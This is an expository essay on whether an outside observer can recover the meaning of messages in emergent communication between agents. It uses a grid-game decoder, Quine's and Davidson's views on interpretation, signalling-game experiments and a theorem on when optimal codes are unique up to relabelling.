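A listener that makes two useful moves to the right must have started in column 1 or 2, because from column 3 its second move would take it into the edge. For the same reason, a useful move up means that it did not start in the top row. That leaves six possible starts and, two columns to the right and one row up from them, six possible goals. Cope and McBurney work through this episode themselves and arrive at the same six cells. The other two episodes work in the same way:

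| Listener's moves | Possible starts | Goals that fit this episode | Goals that fit all episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, up | columns 1–2, rows 1–3 | columns 3–4, rows 2–4 (6 goals) | 6 |
| left, down | columns 2–4, rows 2–4 | columns 1–3, rows 1–3 (9 goals) | (3,2) and (3,3) |
| up, up | any column, rows 1–2 | any column, rows 3–4 (8 goals) | (3,3) |

No single episode comes close to identifying the goal, but together the episodes leave (3,3) as the only possibility. The observer can then work backwards to the listener's starting cells, (1,2), (4,4) and (3,1), so it has recovered the private observations of both the speaker and the listener.

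### A rule for any board

The observer does not have to go through the cells one by one. On a board with $n$ columns, suppose an episode contains $r$ moves to the right. The listener started in column 1 or further right, so the goal is in column $1 + r$ or further right. If another episode contains $l$ moves to the left, the listener started no further right than column $n$, so the goal is no further right than column $n - l$. The same reasoning applies to $u$ moves up and $d$ moves down. If each letter stands for the largest number of such moves in any episode with the message, then

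$$1 + r \;\leq\; \text{goal's column} \;\leq\; n - l, \qquad 1 + u \;\leq\; \text{goal's row} \;\leq\; n - d.$$

The number of goals left is $(n - r - l)(n - u - d)$. In the example this gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ after the first episode, $1 \times 2 = 2$ after the second and $1 \times 1 = 1$ after the third.

The rule gives the same answer if the record of an episode breaks off early. A listener that has gone "right, right, up" and is still travelling must be heading for one of the same six cells as before, all at least two columns to the right of its start and at least one row above it. An incomplete record is less informative only because it may contain fewer moves.

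Under this rule, the observer can identify the goal's column once $r + l = n - 1$. For a goal in one of the middle columns, that happens when one episode has started in the leftmost column and another in the rightmost. The rows work in the same way, so two episodes that start in opposite corners are enough. If every start is equally likely, the observer needs just under ten episodes with the same message, on average, to identify a goal away from the edges of a five-by-five board. After twenty such episodes, the probability that it has identified the goal is about 96 per cent.

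So on this board, an observer can decode a one-to-one code completely without learning which of the $2^{400}$ strategies the listener follows. This is the best result we can get from the argument from rationality. The observer doesn't need to see any goals or starting cells, but must make several assumptions about the team and the board.

### What the observer has to assume

The second step of the procedure is to check whether *any* optimal policy would make the recorded moves. This is easy in the grid game, because every shortest route is part of some optimal strategy. A larger environment may have far too many optimal policies to check. Cope and McBurney point out that an observer needs to check only some of them, as long as these include one from the team's own environment-level class, meaning one that acts in the world exactly as the team does.

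Suppose an observer considers only policies that go sideways first, and the record shows "up, right". A listener with such a policy would have gone right before going up, whatever its start and goal. No cell passes the test in step 2, so the observer is left with no possible goal.

An observer who gets an empty set knows that something is wrong, but a bad choice of policies can also produce a wrong answer without any warning. Suppose the listener always makes its vertical moves first and goes "up, right" from (2,2) to a goal at (3,3). The observer considers a single policy, which makes vertical moves first in the bottom row and sideways moves first everywhere else. This policy is optimal, and it produces "up, right" only from a start in the bottom row. The observer therefore concludes that the goal is (2,2), (3,2) or (4,2), which leaves out the true goal, and it can't detect the mistake from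 the episode.

The procedure also assumes that each message stands for one goal. As the previous section showed, a team can use one message for two neighbouring goals without losing any reward. Suppose "0011" stands for both (2,2) and (3,2). In one episode the goal is (3,2), and the listener starts at (1,2) and goes "right, right". In another the goal is (2,2), and the listener starts at (4,2) and goes "left, left". By the rule above, the goal must be in column 3 or further right and also in column 2 or further left, so no goal fits both episodes.

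Dennett observes that when somebody surprises us, we first revise our view of what they knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they are rational. An observer with an empty set can similarly ask whether the speaker told the listener less than the exact goal. It then has to test pairs of neighbouring cells as well as single cells, and it can use the order of the moves to rule out some pairs. In the earlier example, where only (3,3) was left, allowing for pairs means the message may mean "(3,3)", "(3,3) or the cell above it", or "(3,3) or the cell below it". It cannot mean "(3,3) or (4,3)", because the listener that started at (4,4) went left first, which would have wasted steps if the goal had been (4,3). The observer can similarly use the episode "right, right, up" to rule out the cell to the left of (3,3).

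All these inferences also depend on the listener making no mistakes, since one wasted move can eliminate the true goal.

### A board without edges

In every step of the worked example, the observer learned something because the listener could not have started beyond the edge of the board. Suppose instead that the board wraps round, so that moving right from column 4 leads to column 1 and moving up from the top row leads to the bottom row. A listener can now go "right, right, up" from any of the 16 cells. Each start leads to a different goal, so all 16 goals remain possible. The same is true of every other episode, so the observer can never eliminate any goals.

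Statistics don't help either if two conditions hold. First, the listener is equally likely to start in any cell other than the goal, so the displacement from start to goal is equally likely to be any of the 15 possible ones, wherever the goal is. Second, the listener's route depends only on this displacement, as it does for a listener that always goes sideways first and breaks ties the same way everywhere. Every message then leads to the same routes with the same frequencies, so no number of episodes gives an observer reason to match a message with one goal rather than another. If there are 16 messages, one for each goal, all $16!$ codes (about 21 trillion) fit the record equally well.

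The team on the wrapped board is as rational as the team on the ordinary one, and its listener always takes a shortest route. From that route, an observer can tell only how far the listener went and in what direction. To work out the location, the observer also needs a fixed point, which the edges provide on the ordinary board but the wrapped board lacks. The messages on the wrapped board are therefore much like the states of Dennett's simple thermostat, which would work just as well with a different connection to the world.

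Small changes would break the symmetry. If the listener behaved differently in one part of the board, for example by going up first in a particular column, some messages would lead to different routes from others, and an observer that knew about this behaviour could learn something from the routes. An observer that knew the listener started in some cells more often than in others could also learn something from how often each displacement followed a message.

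### A decoder that learns

Elimination by hand is practical only in a small game with simple rules, so Cope and McBurney also trained neural networks to recover the hidden observations. Their system has three parts, which they trained separately.

The joint policy is a network that takes the goal and the listener's cell and outputs the listener's next move. It uses no messages, so it represents an environment-level strategy. Cope and McBurney trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for learning from rewards by trial and error. Since the speaker never moves and the network receives the full state of the environment, this amounts to training a single agent to walk to a visible goal. The policy reached a high reward within 200 rounds of training.

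The transition model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the move. In this game it has to learn that "right" moves the listener one column to the right unless it is already at the edge. When Cope and McBurney fed the model's predictions back into it to simulate several steps in a row, it made no errors. The last part of the system relies on such simulations.

The state decoder does the actual decoding. It receives a message and a list of moves, and has to produce the goal and the listener's starting cell. Its training never uses the correct answers. The decoder instead proposes a goal and a start, and the system checks whether a rational listener in that situation would have made the recorded moves. One pass goes as follows:

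1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, summarizes the moves $a_0, \ldots, a_L$ as a list of numbers $e$.
2. One network, $G^s$, proposes a goal from the message alone. Another, $G^l$, proposes a starting cell from the message and the summary $e$.
3. The system draws a sample from these proposals to get a complete initial state $\hat{s}_0$, which consists of a column and a row for the goal and a column and a row for the listener.
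4. The joint policy predicts the listener's move in that state. The transition model then applies the move that the listener really made and produces the next state, and the two repeat this until the record ends.
5. A loss function compares the predicted moves with the recorded ones, and the training procedure adjusts the decoder to reduce the loss. The joint policy and the transition model stay as they are.

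Separating the two networks in step 2 serves the same purpose as the intersection in the elimination procedure. $G^s$ takes only the message as input, so it has to propose the same goal in every episode with that message. If it also took the moves as input, it could propose a different goal for each episode, and the message would no longer need a fixed meaning. Cope and McBurney report that using a single network for both proposals does not work.

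Sampling in step 3 creates a technical difficulty. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, and the training procedure has to calculate how a slight change in a proposal would change the loss. A choice between whole columns has no slight changes. The system therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which replaces the choice with a weighted mixture. If the network gives option $i$ a score $\ell_i$, its weight in the mixture is

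$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + z_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + z_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where the $z_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a "temperature". At a high temperature the weights are nearly equal. At a low one almost all the weight falls on a single option, as in a real choice. Cope and McBurney started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 0.5 over 15,000 of the 20,000 training steps, so the decoder worked with blurred positions at first and with nearly definite ones later.

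The loss in step 5 is the *action-reconstruction loss*. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t),$$

where $\pi^*(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t)$ is the probability that the joint policy gives to the recorded move in the predicted state. The loss is small if the recorded moves are what the policy would have done, and large if they would have been surprising. Elimination removes a goal as soon as one episode contradicts it. The decoder only adds a penalty, which it can weigh against a good fit in other episodes.

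### The five-by-five experiment

Cope and McBurney tested the decoder on a five-by-five board under favourable conditions. They used no trained speaker and instead gave each of the 25 goals its own message by a fixed, arbitrary rule. The listener always took the move rated highest under the same joint policy that the decoder used. As Cope and McBurney say, this assumes that the true policy is among those the decoder considers and is the most likely of them. An outsider watching an unfamiliar team could not count on either assumption.

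The simulation ran for eight steps, the length of the longest necessary trip, from one corner to the opposite one. Cope and McBurney discarded episodes that did not finish in that time and those in which the listener started on the goal. After about 10,000 training steps, the decoder's accuracy settled at around 50 per cent and stayed there. For every goal, it had converged on a single answer. The table compares its answers with what a random guess would achieve on average:

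| Distance between predicted and true goal | Goals in the experiment | Average for random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 12 | 1 |
| 1 step | 12 | 3.2 |
| 2 steps | 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 steps or more | 0 | 15.8 |

The decoder learned a great deal about the messages without ever seeing a goal, but it still got 13 of the 25 wrong. These errors seem to come from the way the decoder learns rather than from a lack of data. Each training step used 512 new episodes, or about twenty for each message. If the listener took shortest routes, the elimination rule would have identified most goals from a single such batch and all of them from a few.

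Cope and McBurney take the near misses as a sign that the model found a form of similarity in meaning between messages. There may be a simpler explanation, although nobody has tested it. If the decoder places a goal one column too far to the right, it can compensate by placing the listener's start one column too far to the right as well. The simulated listener then makes the same moves as the real one, provided that the policy takes the same route from the shifted position. This fails only in the episodes where the listener started in the rightmost column, about a fifth of the total, because the shifted start would be off the board. Even in those, many of the recorded moves fit the wrong goal, so the penalty for the error is small.

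An error of two columns would conflict with about two fifths of the episodes, and an error of one column and one row with nearly as many. The training procedure should therefore correct larger errors more easily, which fits the results. On the wrapped board, a shifted start would never fall off the edge, so errors of any size would incur no penalty. Training the decoder on a larger share of episodes that begin at the edges could test this explanation. If it is right, near misses should fall.

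Cope and McBurney call their results preliminary. They tried the method only in this simple game and say it is unclear how well it would work in more complex ones, where an observation might be an image instead of four small numbers. The decoder also recovers only the hidden information and does not learn to take part in the conversation. They suggest combining the decoder with their earlier 2024 work, in which a learner acquired a team's language but could see everything the team saw.

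The limitation Cope and McBurney discuss most specifically concerns context. Because the two agents share no observations, a message's meaning cannot depend on the circumstances, as the meaning of "the other one" does in ordinary conversation. This restriction is built into the decoder, which infers the goal from the message alone. They expect more complex communication systems to require a different architecture.

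## The case that successful behaviour leaves meaning open

On a board that wraps round, a listener can take a shortest route every time, and 21 trillion codes will still fit the observer's record. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that behaviour leaves meaning far more open than this. In *Word and Object* (1960), he argued that two manuals for translating a language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say in any circumstances and still contradict each other in countless places. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

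### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. With no interpreter, the linguist can rely only on what happens around the speakers and how they respond. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a provisional translation.

The linguist learns little by watching alone. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them at a time, so the linguist can't tell that the speaker would have accepted the other two. The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt agreement, together with those that would prompt disagreement.

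With enough questions, the linguist can establish that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. Quine argues that this does not settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. It may refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. A rabbit's parts and current stage are present whenever the rabbit is, so speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same situations whichever of these the word refers to.

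Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point first to the ear and then to the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal, since an ear is not a foot. But the linguist must already have translated the words for "is the same as". If those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a long dispute over whether such questions can settle the meaning. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection that the linguist could just ask, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always adjust the rest of the translation manual to fit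 the answers.

Quine held that the linguist cannot tell which manual is right, and also that there is no objective fact about which one is. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about, say, trees. Quine agreed about the evidence but thought translation had a further problem, because even someone who had settled on a complete theory of the physical world would still be free to choose between manuals. This reply depends on his view that the physical facts, which for language are the speakers' dispositions to respond, must fix any facts about meaning. A reader who rejects that view can accept Quine's rabbit example and still believe that "gavagai" has a definite meaning.

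### The linguist and the observer

Unlike Quine's linguist, who sees the rabbit, the observer of the grid game never sees the goal. If it could, it would learn the code by noting which goals prompt which messages. Quine accepts this kind of knowledge, and treats the match between "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" as an ordinary hypothesis that can be right or wrong and that the linguist can test.

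Quine's gavagai example concerns a choice between meanings that remains open even when the code is known. The message "0011" might mean "the goal is at (3,3)", "go to (3,3)" or "the goal is in none of the other fifteen cells". On all three readings, the speaker sends it in the same situations and the listener makes the same moves. An observer can therefore know exactly what the speaker saw without choosing between the readings, so the example does not show that a team's code is unrecoverable.

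It does show that a wrong interpretation can survive any amount of evidence if a second error cancels the first. The linguist who mistranslates "gavagai" also mistranslates "is the same as", and the two mistakes together fit every answer. An observer of the wrapped board makes the same kind of double error if it shifts every goal and every starting cell by one column. Here, though, the observer has plainly missed a fact, because the speaker saw the goal in one particular cell and anyone who looked at the board could say which.

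Quine adds that the more firmly a sentence is tied to what happens around the speaker, the less its translations can diverge. The edges of the ordinary board provide this kind of tie.

### Davidson's reply

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, thought that an interpreter could get further by making an assumption about the speakers. In *Radical Interpretation* (Davidson, 1973), he asked how someone could know that Kurt, who says "Es regnet", has said that it is raining. The interpreter can observe when Kurt holds the sentence true, but that depends on both what the sentence means and what Kurt believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If Kurt says "Es regnet" in a downpour, he may mean that it is raining and be right, or he may mean that the sun is shining and be wrong.

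Davidson's solution is to fix the beliefs first. Under what philosophers call the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly rational and right about the world, then looks for meanings under which this is true. Piers Rawling says that the speaker's beliefs must be largely true, at least about the immediate surroundings, but doesn't specify what proportion. Davidson thought interpretation requires charity, because if we cannot interpret a creature as having beliefs "largely consistent and true by our own standards", we have no grounds to count it as rational or as saying anything (quoted in The Philosophy Forum's *Davidson*, a commentary on his essay).

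Charity rules out the reading on which Kurt is always wrong about the weather, but it leaves other ambiguities unresolved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Davidson's examples. In one, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to any area 100 miles south of a city in Italy. The sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true on this reading, and so is every other true sentence if the interpreter shifts the remaining words to match. In the other, a woman calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them.

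Davidson thought such choices were as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Two interpreters may describe the same speaker differently, provided each keeps to one scheme. That comparison doesn't apply to the observer's problem. The shift in the "Rome" example has the same form as the shift on the wrapped board, but "the goal is in column 2" and "the goal is in column 3" can't both be true, so they aren't two ways to record one fact.

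The observer also can't use all of Davidson's principle. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, divide it into a principle of coherence, by which the interpreter treats the speaker as largely rational, and a principle of correspondence, by which the interpreter treats the speaker's beliefs as largely true. (They note that the two can conflict, since sometimes an interpreter can make sense of an action only by ascribing a false belief.) An interpreter applies correspondence by looking at the weather when Kurt speaks. The observer of a team can't see the speaker's surroundings, so even if it is sure that the speaker sees them correctly, it has nothing to match the message with.

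The observer has to infer the rest by assuming that the team acts rationally. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, it knows what the team is trying to achieve, so it can infer from an optimal action that the situation was one in which that action was best. It can infer no more than this, and the same action may be best in several situations.

### Five situations and two codes

A small game shows how much this can leave undecided. In each round, one of five situations occurs. All five are equally likely, and each round is independent of the others. Situations 1 to 4 call for act 1, and situation 5 calls for act 2. The team receives 1 for the correct act and 0 otherwise. The speaker sees the situation and sends one of three messages, $a$, $b$ or $c$. The listener chooses act 1 after $a$ or $b$ and act 2 after $c$. Consider two codes for the speaker:

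| Situation | Correct act | Message in code X | Message in code Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $a$ | $a$ |
| 2 | 1 | $a$ | $b$ |
| 3 | 1 | $b$ | $a$ |
| 4 | 1 | $b$ | $b$ |
| 5 | 2 | $c$ | $c$ |

The listener always chooses correctly with either code, so both teams are optimal and share an environment-level strategy. But code X groups the first four situations as {1,2} and {3,4}, while code Y groups them as {1,3} and {2,4}. No relabelling turns one grouping into the other, so the teams belong to different communication-level classes.

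An observer that sees only messages and acts cannot tell them apart. Under both codes, $a$ and $b$ each come up in two fifths of the rounds and $c$ in one fifth. A particular record with $n_a$, $n_b$ and $n_c$ uses of the three messages therefore has the same probability under both:

$$P(\text{record} \mid X) = P(\text{record} \mid Y) = \left(\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{n_a + n_b}\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{n_c}.$$

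By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If the observer considers X and Y equally likely at the start, it should still consider them equally likely after a million rounds, however much computing power it has.

The observer can infer part of the code from the record. Act 2 is correct only in situation 5, so $c$ must mean situation 5, and $a$ and $b$ must each cover some of the other four. The observer can also reject a code that uses $a$ for situation 1 alone, because $a$ would then appear in only a fifth of the rounds. That leaves six codes, in which $a$ stands for two of the four situations and $b$ for the other two.

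There are more possibilities than these six if the speaker may choose at random. A speaker that tosses a coin to choose between $a$ and $b$ in situations 1 to 4 produces a record with the same probabilities, and its listener also earns the full reward. The observer therefore can't tell whether the difference between $a$ and $b$ means anything.

A difference that doesn't affect the team's actions can still be worth decoding, depending on why the observer is listening. Suppose situations 1 to 4 are a fire, a gas leak, a flood and a bomb threat, and act 1 is to leave the building. The listener should leave in all four cases. But an outsider who knew that the team used code X would learn from $a$ that there was a fire or a gas leak, while an outsider who can't tell which code the team used would learn only that there was some emergency.

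The tie between X and Y depends on both the acts and the probabilities of the emergencies. If floods were rarer than gas leaks, $a$ would be more common under code X, which uses it for gas leaks, than under code Y, which uses it for floods. An observer who knew how often each emergency occurred could then tell the two codes apart by counting how often $a$ was sent.

The listener is in much the same position as the observer. It earns the full reward by leaving the building after $a$ or $b$, and it doesn't need to know which emergencies they stand for.

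### Agents that succeed without understanding each other

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, ran an experiment in which this kind of ignorance led two agents to use the same signals in opposite ways. They were testing a common assumption in research on emergent communication, that agents which coordinate successfully must interpret their signals the same way. They were interested in mixed populations of humans and machines that perceive the world very differently, and modelled the extreme case, in which the two agents are in separate environments and have almost no observations in common.

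The game is Lewis's signalling game with two states and two actions. The speaker sees a light that is red or green and sends a signal. The listener, in another room, sees only the signal and then opens or closes a switch. Both receive the same reward, 1 for the correct action and −1 for the wrong one. The speaker never sees what the listener did, and the listener never sees the light. Two reward functions are possible:

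| Light | $R_1$: open | $R_1$: close | $R_2$: open | $R_2$: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Green | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each run of the experiment used one of them, chosen at random, and the agents did not know which. Every agent spoke in some episodes and listened in others. Each agent kept running totals of the reward that each signal had earned when sent in a given state, and of the reward that each action had earned in response to a given signal. The agents favoured whatever had earned the most, but they also made some choices at random, at a rate that fell from 20 per cent to zero over the first 5,000 episodes. A speaker with no suitable signal for a state invented a new one.

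Kondylidis and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Each run had two phases of 10,000 episodes. The agents developed their signals in the first phase and met a new partner in the second. The experimenters recorded the reward and whether the listener had met the speaker's intent, meaning that the speaker would have chosen the same action on hearing that signal.

| Agents in the first phase | Reward | Intent met | Change for the second phase | Reward | Intent met |
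|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three, with two kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | The two may interact | 0.71 | 69% |

Pairs of agents learned to coordinate perfectly, yet in half of the episodes, on average, the listener did something that the speaker would not have done in its place. According to Kondylidis and colleagues, the listener met the speaker's intent almost always in about 40 per cent of runs and almost never in another 40 per cent. The standard deviation they report suggests an even sharper split. It rose from 0.15 after 100 episodes to 0.49 after 10,000, close to the maximum of about 0.50 for a share that averages 49 per cent. The average hardly changed in that time, so runs that began with a mixture of habits settled at one extreme or the other.

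### The two equilibria

Both outcomes are stable because each agent keeps its habits as a speaker separate from its habits as a listener. A pair therefore needs two codes, one for messages from agent A to agent B and another for messages from B to A, and success in one direction has no bearing on the other. Suppose the reward function is $R_1$, so that red calls for "open", and the signals are $x$ and $y$:

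| Habit | Shared meanings | Reversed meanings |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks | red → $x$, green → $y$ | red → $x$, green → $y$ |
| B listens | $x$ → open, $y$ → close | $x$ → open, $y$ → close |
| B speaks | red → $x$, green → $y$ | red → $y$, green → $x$ |
| A listens | $x$ → open, $y$ → close | $x$ → close, $y$ → open |

Every message in both columns leads to the correct action. In the right-hand column, however, A sends $x$ when the light is red, and would itself close the switch if it received $x$. If A assumes that B interprets signals as A does, it will conclude that closing the switch is the correct response to red. B will reach the same false conclusion from its own habits. Both agents will then believe that the reward function is $R_2$, and because they always succeed, they will never see evidence that they are wrong.

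This is Davidson's emerald example with rewards in place of colours. An agent that has to work out both what its partner means and what the environment rewards can be wrong about both and still act successfully, because the two errors can cancel out.

The reversed pair runs into trouble when agent C joins, because C hears $x$ from A when the light is red and from B when it is green, and it responds the same way regardless of who sent the signal. Whatever C does on hearing $x$ will be wrong for one of its partners. To fix this, A or B would have to change a usage that has worked for 10,000 episodes and still works between the two of them. New signals may help when C speaks, and these populations did end up with 2.75 signals on average where two would have been enough, but the conflict remains when C listens. The runs with shared meanings recovered after C joined. If they all returned to a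 reward of 1, the overall average of 0.80 means that the other runs averaged only about 0.6.

Three agents that interact from the start avoid the problem, and a little algebra shows why. With two states and two signals there are only two ways to match signals with states. Write $s_i$ for the match that agent $i$ uses when it speaks and $l_i$ for the one it relies on when it listens. Agent $i$ succeeds in speaking to agent $j$ only if $s_i = l_j$. For two agents the conditions are

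$$s_A = l_B \quad \text{and} \quad s_B = l_A,$$

and nothing connects them, so the two directions agree only by chance. With a third agent, $s_A = l_C$ and $s_B = l_C$ as well, which forces $s_A = s_B$. The remaining conditions make all six quantities equal.

In the restricted experiment, A and B could both talk to C but not to each other. The conditions then fall into two separate sets, $s_A = s_B = l_C$ and $s_C = l_A = l_B$, so the reversal is possible again. These equalities also imply that A and B will use signals in the same way, even though they never talk to each other. Kondylidis and colleagues found roughly this when they repeated the experiment with two groups of two. Agents from the same group had an average alignment score of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the whole population.

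They found the same pattern with unequal rewards and with three states and three actions. They concluded from these results that shared meanings require at least three agents that all interact with each other.

### When the reward function is known

The experiments refute the claim that successful coordination proves mutual understanding. They are weaker evidence against the argument from rationality, because Cope and McBurney's observer knows the reward function and these agents did not. Kondylidis and colleagues withheld it because agents could have used it to work out what they had not seen. If A knew that $R_1$ was in force, sent $x$ on red and received 1, it could infer that B had opened the switch, and therefore that B's response to $x$ was the opposite of A's own.

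An outside observer that knows the reward function can decode even a reversed pair. Suppose A sends $x$ and B opens the switch. If the agents always succeed and red calls for "open", the light was red. If B later sends $x$ and A closes the switch, the light was green that time. The observer only has to keep a separate code for each speaker. If it assumed that $x$ meant the same from both agents, elimination would rule out both red and green, leaving $x$ with no possible meaning. In the grid game only one agent speaks, so the observer needs only one code.

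An observer that doesn't know the reward function is no better off than the agents. A may be sending $x$ on red under $R_1$, to a listener that opens the switch, or sending $x$ on green under $R_2$, to the same listener. The messages, actions and rewards are identical in the two cases, so even an observer that is certain the agents are succeeding can't tell which colour $x$ stands for.

Knowing the reward function therefore resolves the ambiguity in these experiments, but it does not help with codes X and Y. The observer of that game already knows the reward for every act in every situation. Because the rewards are the same for a fire as for a flood, the observer cannot tell from the listener's correct response which one the speaker saw.

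## The case that a suitable task leaves only the labels open

An observer can't tell codes X and Y apart because their game calls for the same act in four of its five situations. A different game might not have this problem. On this view, ambiguity is a property of the task, and someone who knows the task well enough can work out in advance how much of a code will be ambiguous.

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) compares two standard games. In a reconstruction game, the listener has to reproduce the speaker's input, while in a discrimination game it only has to pick that input out of a set of candidates. If the listener can learn any response, every optimal code for the reconstruction game uses the same message only for similar inputs. An optimal code for the discrimination game may use the same message for inputs that have nothing in common.

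### A single orbit

Chauhan and Bera state this view most clearly. They prove that under certain conditions all optimal codes for a task are the same apart from their labels. They call the set of all codes that relabelling can turn a code into its orbit, so these optimal codes form a single orbit. The two signalling systems in Lewis's game form one orbit. On the two-by-two board with two messages, the optimal codes that name the goal's row form one orbit, and those that name its column form another.

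Suppose each message can carry at most $R$ bits, so that the speaker has at most $2^R$ messages. The theorem states that the set of optimal codes is

$$\mathrm{Opt}(R) = \{\,g(\mu^*) : g \in \hat{G}\,\},$$

where $\mu^*$ is any one optimal code and $\hat{G}$ is the set of allowed relabellings. It has three main conditions. The message budget must bind, which means that the team has too few messages to do as well as it could with an unlimited supply. The speaker must use its code for a family of tasks that is varied enough for every distinction in the code to matter. Finally, no two different partitions may tie for the highest value.

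A finite game has finitely many partitions. If the listener makes the best use of what it hears, the team's value depends only on the partition, since the listener can attach any response to any label. If no two partitions tie for the highest value, every optimal code has the same partition, and codes with the same partition differ only by a relabelling.

The other two conditions matter, even though the argument seems to rely only on the absence of ties, because they exclude ties that no choice of rewards could break. A speaker with a spare message can split one of its groups in any way, and the listener can respond to both halves as it did to the whole. All these codes have the same value, whatever the rewards are.

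The condition on variety excludes distinctions that a team could drop without doing worse. Chauhan and Bera require that a team lose at least a fixed amount $\kappa > 0$ if it merges two groups of its best code. In a game where one speaker sends one message, a binding budget already ensures that merging makes the team do worse. Otherwise, the speaker could use the freed message for a situation that the team handles badly, and the team would do better than with its best code. This argument can fail in longer games, where the speaker may have nothing useful to report at the first step and too much at the second. The budget then binds, but the speaker can use its first message in any way.

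The remaining condition can easily fail in games that people design. These tend to have rewards of 0 and 1, equally likely situations and symmetrical boards, which make exact ties common. If rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range, ties would almost never occur.

### Two, three and four messages

Chauhan and Bera checked the theorem by listing every code in a small family of tasks and counting the orbits of optimal ones:

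| Messages | Bits | Highest value | Does the budget bind? | Orbits of optimal codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.950 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 0.975 | yes | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.000 | no, it is exactly enough | 1 |

A simple card game has the same values and the same numbers of orbits, and it shows where the extra orbit comes from. The speaker sees a card that is red or black and high or low, with all four kinds equally likely, and sends a message. The listener must then name either the card's colour or its height. The question is about colour in nine rounds out of ten, and the speaker doesn't know which question will come. The team earns 1 for a correct answer.

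With two messages, the speaker should name the colour. The listener then always answers the colour question correctly and guesses the height correctly half the time, so the team earns $0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac12 = 0.95$. Every other way to divide the four kinds of card into two groups earns less. With four messages, each kind has its own message and the team earns 1.

With three messages, the speaker can name the colour and also give the height for one colour, either red or black. The listener then knows the height of half the cards and guesses the rest, which earns $0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac34 = 0.975$. The code that gives the height of red cards and the code that gives the height of black cards are both optimal, but they group the cards differently, so they belong to different orbits.

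A tight message budget therefore does not by itself guarantee a unique code. A third message makes the team more successful but its code less predictable, and a fourth makes the code predictable again. Breaking the tie between the three-message codes requires an asymmetry in the task. If 60 per cent of the cards were red, giving the height of red cards would earn 0.98 and giving that of black cards 0.97, so only one orbit would remain.

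The relative weights of the tasks also matter. If the two questions were equally common, a speaker with two messages could do equally well by naming the colour, naming the height, or singling out any one of the four kinds of card. There would then be six orbits instead of one. Chauhan and Bera likewise found that uniqueness can appear or disappear as the weights of the tasks change, and that it fails in symmetrical cases.

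The theorem concerns what someone could work out from the task alone. An observer also has a record of the listener's actions, which can help tell orbits apart. In the card game with three messages, suppose the listener answers "red" after two of the messages and "black" after the third. Then the speaker must be giving the height of red cards. So an observer can sometimes decode a team's messages even though the task has several orbits of optimal codes.

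A single orbit doesn't determine the labels either. In the card game, the observer needs only a few rounds to see which message leads to the answer "red", but on a board that wraps around, no number of episodes would be enough to identify the labels.

### Labels that change with the context

The relabellings in $\hat{G}$ are more flexible than the ones in Cope and McBurney's definition. Suppose a speaker sees a light at every step, which is red or green, and reports its colour with the message $x$ or $y$. Both agents know the number of the step. One team always uses the same labels, and another reverses them on odd steps:

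| What the speaker sees | Fixed labels | Labels reversed on odd steps |
|---|---|---|
| Red, even step | $x$ | $x$ |
| Green, even step | $y$ | $y$ |
| Red, odd step | $x$ | $y$ |
| Green, odd step | $y$ | $x$ |

Both listeners learn the colour at every step, so the two teams can act identically. Cope and McBurney nevertheless count the two codes as different, because their definition requires a single bijection $\phi$ that turns one code into the other in every situation. Matching the codes requires $\phi(x) = x$ when the light is red on an even step and $\phi(y) = x$ when it is red on an odd step, but a bijection cannot send both $x$ and $y$ to $x$.

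Chauhan and Bera allow a separate exchange of labels for each context, where a context is everything all the agents know at that moment, such as the step number and the messages so far. Under this rule, the two codes belong to the same orbit. The context has to be shared because a listener could not interpret a speaker that reversed its labels based on something only the speaker had seen.

The theorem requires relabellings that can change from step to step. If the team reports the light for ten steps and can choose its labels afresh at each one, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good codes. These relabellings can turn any code into any other, so the codes form one orbit. If the relabelling had to be the same at every step, it could only turn each code into the one with every label swapped, and the codes would form 512 orbits of two.

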